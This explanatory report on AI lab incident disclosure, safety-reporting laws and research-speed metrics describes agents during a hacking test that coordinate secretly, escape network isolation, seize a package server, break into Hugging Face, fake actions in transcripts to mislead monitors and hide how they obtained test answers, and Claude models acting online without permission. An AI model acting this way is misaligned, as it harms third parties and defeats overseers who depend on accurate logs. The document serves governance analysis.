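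The operators had already announced changes to their rules that April, after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to appeal to voters and differed from the one it released. Stanford HAI still warned in 2026 that a model's position may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. The ECI avoids this problem because Epoch AI leaves out chess-style ratings, which don't fit a scale from 0 to 100%. But a lab can also try many variants on an ordinary benchmark before it publishes one score, and release tables seldom include the number of attempts.

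## What do incident reports tell, and what do they leave out?

Incident reports rarely give the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, just as labs seldom publish how many attempts lie behind a benchmark score. They are otherwise easier to check than scoreboards, because an incident has dates and often a victim who may have records to compare with the lab's account. OpenAI and Anthropic both published incident reports in the summer of 2026, mostly about agents that got into other organisations' computer systems while the labs were testing the agents' hacking ability.

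### The parts of an incident report

A full incident report has six parts. The table applies them to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

| Part | Question it answers | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How did the lab find out? | A security alert on 19 July, which staff linked to Hugging Face the next day |
| Timeline | What happened, and when? | Events from 20 April, when agents first left a file on a shared server, to the clean-up on 20 July |
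| Cause | Why did it happen? | Impossible tasks, very persistent models, messages between agents and unknown software flaws |
| Scope | Which models and systems did it involve? | An internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol; systems at Hugging Face, at OpenAI and at other companies |
| Harm | What damage did it do? | Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and copied four private code repositories |
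| Remedy | What has the lab changed? | Stricter network isolation, wider monitoring of agents' reasoning and new rules for escalating alerts |

How quickly a lab seems to have reacted depends largely on what it treats as the trigger. OpenAI went public on 21 July, two days after the alert, but its staff had seen warning signs well before then. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool picked up agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplies software packages. OpenAI took the server offline, brought up a rebuilt one and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before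 the break-in at Hugging Face began.

OpenAI took 24 days to go public, counting from 27 June. That count is a little unfair, since the break-in hadn't happened yet on that date. But the two-day figure leaves out the weeks in which OpenAI could have prevented it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* traces the agents' behaviour back more than two months. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

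### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Some agents found each other through the shared package server, pooled what they had learned and got online. There they found exposed login details belonging to users of Hugging Face and other services. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these details and further software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems.

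Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but it had already replaced two. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, finding the login details is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation, so both companies' records support the link.

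OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, and they published a joint report on the same day as OpenAI's. The joint report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's (Fortune, 2026). According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

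The investigators worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent attackers. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from agents that had used the main message board. METR estimates that the final set covers a little over 90% of what agents did on that board during the period.

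The three investigators couldn't read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also couldn't run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

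OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, perhaps because nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its remedies were adequate, so readers have only OpenAI's account of those questions.

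### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and METR give different reasons for the agents' break-in. OpenAI describes it mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Fortune (2026) gave a similar explanation in its July coverage of Hugging Face's own post-mortem. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not obtained the answer in the intended way, so they didn't simply submit those answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores without attacking anyone.

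This affects which remedy makes sense. Storing answers more securely doesn't stop agents that already have them from hiding how they got them. The accounts overlap, since OpenAI also describes attempts to trick the scorer, but it says it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

The reports also seem to disagree about tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found that agents had successfully faked actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, appearing to run one command while running another. It describes these fakes as small tests that were easy to spot. Both statements could be true if the logs faithfully recorded what the agents pretended to do. But someone who read only OpenAI's sentence might conclude that the transcripts were a reliable record of the agents' actions.

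The figures for impossible tasks differ too. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that about 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI's figure can be lower because agents can sometimes solve a task in an unintended way. Its count supports the view that impossible tasks drove the behaviour, because those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

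OpenAI says the monitoring it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also says the instructions and software used in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. Both claims are plausible, but METR did not review either, and OpenAI already knew what the monitor had to find when it made the monitoring claim.

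Neither report can establish whether the records are complete. Agents regained administrator control of the package server on 19 July, so they could have changed the messages before OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thinks extensive changes are unlikely but can't rule them out. The investigators also didn't assess whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

METR's independence also had limits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report, and it allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than a hundred. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also admits that the investigators considered whether the report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions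 while drafting. METR stands by its conclusions, but its wording may be less blunt than it would have been without that concern.

### Who made the 2026 incidents public

The table gives the dates of six incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), listed in one row, is a government body that tests frontier models. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations in which Claude breached three organisations dated back to April, and Reuters covered the fourth breach in September.

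| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found it | First publication | Delay from event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI | 5 days; 10 days for OpenAI |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
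| An early Claude Opus 4.6 gets into a third party's systems | January | August | September, by Anthropic | About 8 months |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without permission online during an AISI test | Before 4 August | AISI ran the test | 4 August, by AISI | Unknown |
| Contractors misuse Anthropic's models | Several weeks up to April | April | 14 August, by Anthropic | About 4 months from the end |
| Anthropic's biological safeguards are off for contractors | May 2025 to April 2026 | By April | 14 August, by Anthropic | 15 months from the start |

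Anthropic was the first to publish four of the six incidents. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion. AISI reported the incident in its own test, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges.

Labs don't necessarily disclose most of their incidents. The public learns of an undisclosed incident only when someone else notices it, as happened with the German wiki page that OpenAI's agents had taken over. A lab may also be the first to publish an incident that someone else found. Anthropic learned of the contractors' misuse from an outside tip. It found the January breach in August, while preparing transcripts for METR.

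Some of these incidents took much longer to discover than to disclose. The January breach went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic disclosed it about a month after finding it. A legal deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only that last month. By contrast, Anthropic knew about both contractor cases in April and disclosed them in August.

### Eleven months without a safeguard

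In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed the failure of its biological safeguards, which are programs called classifiers that detect and block requests for help with biological weapons. Anthropic first released models with these classifiers in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models.

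About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic now thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging that would normally have shown the blocking was off. As a result, no reviewer saw the traffic, and nobody could find it later without going back to the raw transcripts.

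To check for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen ones from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

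This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 is good at recognising dangerous requests, including those spread over several harmless-looking questions. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

The failure had already undermined an earlier transparency report. Anthropic published its February risk report while the safeguards were still off and had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

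The contractors' misuse took place on the same platforms. A few people at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without its biological safeguards. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and says nobody took model weights or customer data.

### A review written by Claude

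Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 judge whether a draft of the August report misrepresented, omitted or redacted too much of what the company knew. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and it finished in 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it first pointed out that it had a conflict of interest, as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and then called the section candid and largely faithful.

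The model criticized one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Its third criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. The model argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract version.

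Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but the incident stayed redacted. It said the first two criticisms would have been worth covering in more detail if there had been more time.

The review is valuable mainly because the reviewer had access to company records, since no ordinary reader could have known that the incident existed. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what to publish from its answer. A model that reads a large company's records in 24 minutes may also miss a lot, or misjudge how important an incident was. An outside investigator allowed to see the redacted passage could check that judgement fairly easily.

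In the same review, the model wrote that senior people had disagreed over whether to raise the company's rating of alignment risk, the risk that its models act against human intentions. Anthropic raised it from very low to low. The Claude Fable 5.1 system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of risk reports at first but now welcomes them, because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it didn't have to. The newsletter's favourable view assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. The redacted incident doesn't prove that assumption wrong, but it shows that at least one important case is missing.

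### Near misses and missing denominators

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because they are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. AI labs mostly disclose near misses as background to more serious incidents. For example, OpenAI's August report describes agents replacing a trusted piece of software on the package server with a doctored version. OpenAI found no evidence that anything had run the doctored version. The public might never have heard of this without the break-in at Hugging Face.

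There are probably many more incidents. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of others across all the major AI companies. METR wants labs to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the lab's own investigation.

A denominator is the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were among "tens of thousands" that had been launched, but OpenAI redacted the exact number. The share that joined would be 6% if there were 20,000 agents and 1.3% if there were 90,000. An average would also hide large differences, since agents were more likely to join when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer.

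Anthropic did disclose that it found its first three breaches by scanning 141,006 test runs, which works out to about one breach per 47,000 runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar asked which period, models and types of test those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been no other incidents.

Anthropic later explained that it had scanned runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but had missed a set that also had access. The fourth breach was in that set. The choice of runs also affects the breach rate. If Anthropic had also run 1.4 million tests with no possible internet connection, including them would have made breaches look about eleven times rarer without making Claude any safer.

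Incident reports leave out incidents that nobody has detected, but a lab can estimate how many there are by planting known cases in its records and checking how many a search finds. If the search finds 80 of 100 planted cases and four real ones, a reasonable guess is that there were five real ones in total. The estimate works only if the planted cases are about as hard to find as the real ones.

Incident reports are also a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's agents found new software flaws and got into a well-defended company, which is stronger evidence of hacking ability than a high score on a prepared test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model involved as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack did not take a much larger model than the one on sale. But hundreds of agents worked for days, and OpenAI redacted how much they could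 spend. What the attack shows about the model's ability depends on whether it cost a few thousand dollars or several million.

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, calls the episode "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. There is good evidence that it was a major warning shot, since the agents coordinated on a large scale and knew that the attack was outside their task. The suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast about whether later models will be harder to catch, and a report on a single incident provides little evidence for or against it.

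### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of incidents that the public hears about is the product of four things:

published incidents = runs × incidents per run × share detected × share published

Suppose a lab publishes every incident it detects. Last year it carried out 10,000 runs, one in every 1,000 led to an incident, and the lab detected half of those incidents, so it published five. The table shows three ways that number could double this year.

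| | Runs | Incidents per 1,000 runs | Share detected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10,000 | 1 | 50% | 5 |
| Agents misbehave more often | 10,000 | 2 | 50% | 10 |
| The lab uses more agents | 20,000 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| The lab detects more | 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 10 |

The first change is bad news about the models. The second means more total harm from models that are no worse than before, and the third is good news about the lab. A steady count can also be misleading. If the lab quadruples its runs and detects only one incident in eight instead of one in two, it still publishes five, although the true number has risen from 10 to 40.

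The cluster of incidents in the summer of 2026 is clearly due in part to detection. All four of Anthropic's breaches became public between late July and September, but the earliest happened in January. Anthropic's count rose because it searched old records and then searched more of them, and a lab that had never searched would have reported no breaches.

Use was probably rising too, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's scoreboards show rapid growth in the number of hours that agents run. To separate the causes, a lab would have to publish the number of runs alongside the number of incidents, and apply the same search to old and new records. The search would also have to be equally good at finding old and new kinds of misbehaviour, which is hard to guarantee when agents try to hide what they did.

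### The reasons for withholding

Security is the most obvious reason to withhold information about an incident, because a detailed account of an unfixed flaw helps attackers. OpenAI told the maker of its package server about one flaw on 6 July and later helped test the fixes. Security is a reason to withhold technical details, usually only until a fix is available, but not the date of an incident or the number of agents involved. OpenAI published a very detailed technical account about six weeks after the break-in, so security alone seldom seems to require withholding a report for months.

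Labs also want to protect third parties. OpenAI's report doesn't name the company whose service the agents used to store files, calling it "Organization 1". OpenAI says it has found no evidence of harm beyond the use of one customer's account there. Leaving out a victim's name may be considerate, but it prevents journalists from asking the company whether it agrees. Outsiders can check OpenAI's version of the main attack against Hugging Face's public account, but they have no equivalent account from Organization 1. A lab can also disclose that an incident happened without naming the victim.

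Competition was the stated reason for many of the redactions in METR's report, including those about how OpenAI had trained and used the internal research model. A rival could plausibly learn something from these details, but outsiders would also need them to judge whether other models are likely to behave the same way. OpenAI let METR paraphrase many of the agents' thoughts that it would not let METR quote. Labs could treat other sensitive details similarly, for example by giving a range instead of an exact budget.

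A lab that is still investigating an incident has good reason to delay its conclusions, but less reason to delay announcing that the incident happened. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July and an update on 29 July, nearly a month before its full report. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month lapse in its safeguards about four months after the lapse ended. The company says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same problem. Another lab with the same fault could have used those four months to find and fix it.

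Reporting incidents quickly can also make the reports less accurate. Anthropic explains that it used AI agents to search its transcripts partly because it wanted to disclose the breaches quickly, and its first count was too low. A lab can reduce the harm by stating from the start which records it has and hasn't searched, so readers know that an initial count of three breaches could rise.

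## What must labs report by law, and who may read it?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act require the largest labs to publish or file safety documents and report serious incidents to a regulator. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Regulators receive much of this information in confidence, and none of the four laws requires a lab to report how fast its own research is accelerating.

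| Law and duty | Recipient | Deadline | Does the public see it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Anyone, on the lab's website | Changes within 30 days | Yes, except redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Anyone, on the lab's website | By the model's release | Yes, except redactions | $1 million per violation |
| California: summary of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the lab sets | No | $1 million per violation |
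| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, also the police or another safety authority | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only anonymised yearly totals | $1 million per violation |
| New York: framework and transparency report | Anyone, on the lab's website | As in California | Yes, except redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
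| New York: critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly reports on AI safety from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU: safety framework and model report | The European Commission's AI Office | Framework within five business days; model report by release | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
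| EU: serious incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish | As above |
| Illinois: yearly audit, from 2028 | State emergency agency and attorney general | 30 days | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |

### What California requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The full text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of these companies to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

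The law does not specify where a threshold should be. A lab may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A lab must publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and a system card counts as one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. In 2025, Google published the system card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. A large developer that did the same with a frontier model would now break the law, unless it had shared the model mainly for development or testing.

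A lab does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff use. Instead, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and within the office only staff with a specific need may read them. The state may therefore know more than the public about a lab's strongest model, but the law does not list what a summary should contain, so the lab largely decides how much more the state learns.

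SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. The only incident that counts without actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it.

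Few of the incidents of summer 2026 clearly meet this definition. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Some agents faked actions in their transcripts, which could count as deception if it made a catastrophe materially more likely. The lab is the first to judge whether it did. Anthropic's missing biological safeguards would probably not count, since a safeguard can fail without causing harm. The attorney general could still sue a lab for such a failure if it meant the lab had not followed its own framework.

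A report that satisfies the law can also be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain" description, and state whether the event involved internal use. It doesn't have to give the cause or the remedy, though OpenAI's account of the break-in, published in August, included both.

### New York's deadline and Illinois' audit

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports the act requires as identical to California's, though the wording may differ slightly. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that, under the deal behind the law, labs would have to explain how they "handle" risks, not just how they "approach" them, and describe their measures in "detail".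 That wording could matter in practice because New York's new office can make rules.

The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A lab will often know little after three days. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law lets labs amend their reports later. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that the office will also publish yearly reports on AI safety from 2028. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk management, notes that private parties cannot sue under it.

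Illinois adopted the same 72-hour deadline in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) and, unlike the other two states, also requires audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. Illinois may have to decide whether an auditor could accept free use of a lab's models, as METR did for its August investigation at OpenAI.

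The auditor checks whether the lab complies with the act's framework requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Such an audit could reveal that a lab never ran a test it had promised, but it is less likely to reveal that the lab chose a weak test.

Employees are another possible check on reports that outsiders can't read. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal channel, monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as ways Illinois goes beyond California. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who thought the lab had understated its research speed would usually have to rely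 on California's general whistleblower law.

### What the EU's AI Office sees

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents without undue delay.

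The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice turns these general duties into specific ones. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the act. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of the code.

Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A lab has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Because the EU's rules can require labs to report a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, they probably cover more of the 2026 incidents than California's do.

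### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. The companies committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

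The accord and the Illinois law both provide for outside audits, but the results go to different readers. Illinois will require a lab to publish a redacted report and send the results to two state authorities. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company could pass a much easier audit than another.

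The federal government's own reviews of new models are also hard for outsiders to follow. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The White House then decided not to publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

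### Does any law require a lab to report its acceleration?

California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require labs to report information about risk, but a lab can comply fully without stating how fast its research is moving or how much of that speed comes from AI.

The state frameworks come closest to requiring disclosure of research progress when a lab chooses to include a threshold for automated research. The lab must then follow its own rule, and a false statement about doing so can lead to a penalty. But SB 53 doesn't require such a threshold. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Fast research could make each of these more likely, but the definition doesn't include it. A lab can also keep its research threshold in a separate voluntary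 policy, which SB 53 doesn't require it to follow. Even a binding threshold would produce only a finding on whether the lab had crossed it, as in Anthropic's system cards.

A lab might mention acceleration in its confidential summaries to California if it believed that automated research made losing control of a model more likely, but it would not have to give a figure.

The EU's code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that signatories should consider as possible sources of systemic risk. Under the code, signatories also estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached so far. This estimate gives some indication of how fast they expect to progress, but it forecasts risk rather than measuring research speed. Signatories send the full version to the AI Office.

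### OpenAI's proposal

To close this gap, OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June 2026, a blueprint for a federal law that names progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) among the severe risks to address. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, would develop standards for independent assessments that give policymakers "ongoing visibility into progress toward RSI" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release.

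OpenAI wrote in its September scoreboard that it and other companies should have to track this progress publicly, and repeated in November that labs "should be required to track and publicly report" indicators of it. A duty to inform the public is stronger than a duty to inform policymakers, because a regulator can receive details that a company would never publish.

OpenAI has made a similar proposal internationally. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from 21 September, calls for common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that these could include shared severity levels and measures of how well people oversee automated research. OpenAI stressed that such standards would not automatically lead to licences or compulsory reviews before release.

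OpenAI's blueprint also asks Congress to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes the plan as "reverse federalism" because the plan would write the substance of the state laws into federal law. Labs would then face one set of rules instead of several. But if Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker version, the public could get less information than it does now.

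Trade secrets are an obvious objection to compulsory indicators. OpenAI says it will balance openness against the need to protect "security and proprietary information". Such exceptions can remove a lot of information. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might limit further acceleration. The objection is much weaker for a single figure than for that kind of detail, because a rival learns little about a lab's methods from an acceleration of "between 1.5x and 2x". SB 53 already has a workable compromise for safety documents. A lab may redact trade secrets, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the original text for five years.

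Labs could also game the indicators. If a law required each lab to report the share of its research that AI leads, a lab could shift the figure by changing how often staff approve agents' steps or how many small checks it automates. The lab would not have made a false statement, so a ban on misleading claims would do little to stop it. Requiring several indicators would help, because it is harder to adjust records of computing power, working hours and task success together without leaving an inconsistency an auditor could find.

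The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has agreed on a measure. OpenAI concedes that counts of code are easy to collect but hard to interpret, while more direct measures of research progress are difficult to develop and validate. Labs also publish different things, and Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed or as good as OpenAI's. A law could force companies to use the same definitions, but choosing them now might lock in a poor measure. OpenAI changed its main measure of agents' success between September and November. Lawmakers could allow such changes but require a lab to report both the old and new measures for a year, so that readers could still follow the trend.

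### Compliance and enforcement by December 2026

By December 2026, only the Californian and European duties had taken effect. To check compliance with SB 53, outsiders can see whether a lab has published a framework, released a system card with the model and explained its redactions, but not whether it sent its summaries of internal risk or reported an incident within 15 days.

Starting on 1 January 2027, California must produce a summary of its incident reports for the legislature and the governor. The summary will combine incidents and leave out companies' names, so readers will be able to learn how many incidents the state reviewed but not which lab had them. The total will cover only incidents that meet the narrow legal definition, so it could be zero even for a period like the summer of 2026.

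SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Anthropic didn't know about the lapse in its biological safeguards when it issued its February risk report, for example, a court applying this exception would have to decide whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can request documents and information from a lab, and it can fine a company that refuses or gives a misleading answer. A request doesn't mean the Commission has found a violation. The public may never read the replies, because the act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets in them.

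For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, while California's is $1 million per violation. A lab that feared losing a month's lead over its competitors might well accept California's fine. It would have more to fear from the lawsuit, in which the attorney general could reveal records that the lab had kept private.

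## Why would a lab publish such figures, and what does silence mean?

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to publish figures on how much AI was speeding up their research, yet both did so in September 2026. Economists have studied why companies volunteer information since the early 1980s. Their basic result is that silence should be rare, because buyers will assume the worst about a seller who withholds information. That result depends on conditions AI labs mostly don't meet, so a lab's silence about its research speed can mean that progress is slow, that it is very fast, or that nobody has measured it.

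### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can't lie about it, but can choose how much to reveal. In his example, the seller has a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller gives no number, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by promising at least three. Likewise, if the seller promises at least six, the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six. The seller knows that buyers reason this way and therefore reveals the true number.

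The same thing happens with many sellers. Suppose labs' research progress is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Outsiders value a lab at its score if it publishes one, and at the average of all silent labs if it doesn't. If only labs above 80 publish, the silent ones average 40, so every lab between 40 and 80 would gain by publishing. Once those labs publish, the rest average 20, so labs above 20 would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab at zero has nothing to gain.

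Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. Buyers should respond with "extreme skepticism" if communication is free and they can detect when the salesman withholds something. The second condition is a problem for readers of lab reports, because someone who doesn't know that a lab surveyed its staff can't notice that the survey is missing.

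Grossman's result also depends on claims being easy to check after the sale. Anyone can count apples or weigh a diamond, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to check. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26% of its research is in between, because the company has defined "leads" but outsiders don't have the records.

Grossman suggests that when buyers can't check quality itself, a seller can guarantee something related that buyers can observe. For example, few people can judge how well a car is built, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. AI labs offer no such guarantee. If a lab's research really has doubled in speed, better models should eventually follow, but the lab owes nobody compensation if they don't.

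### When publishing is costly

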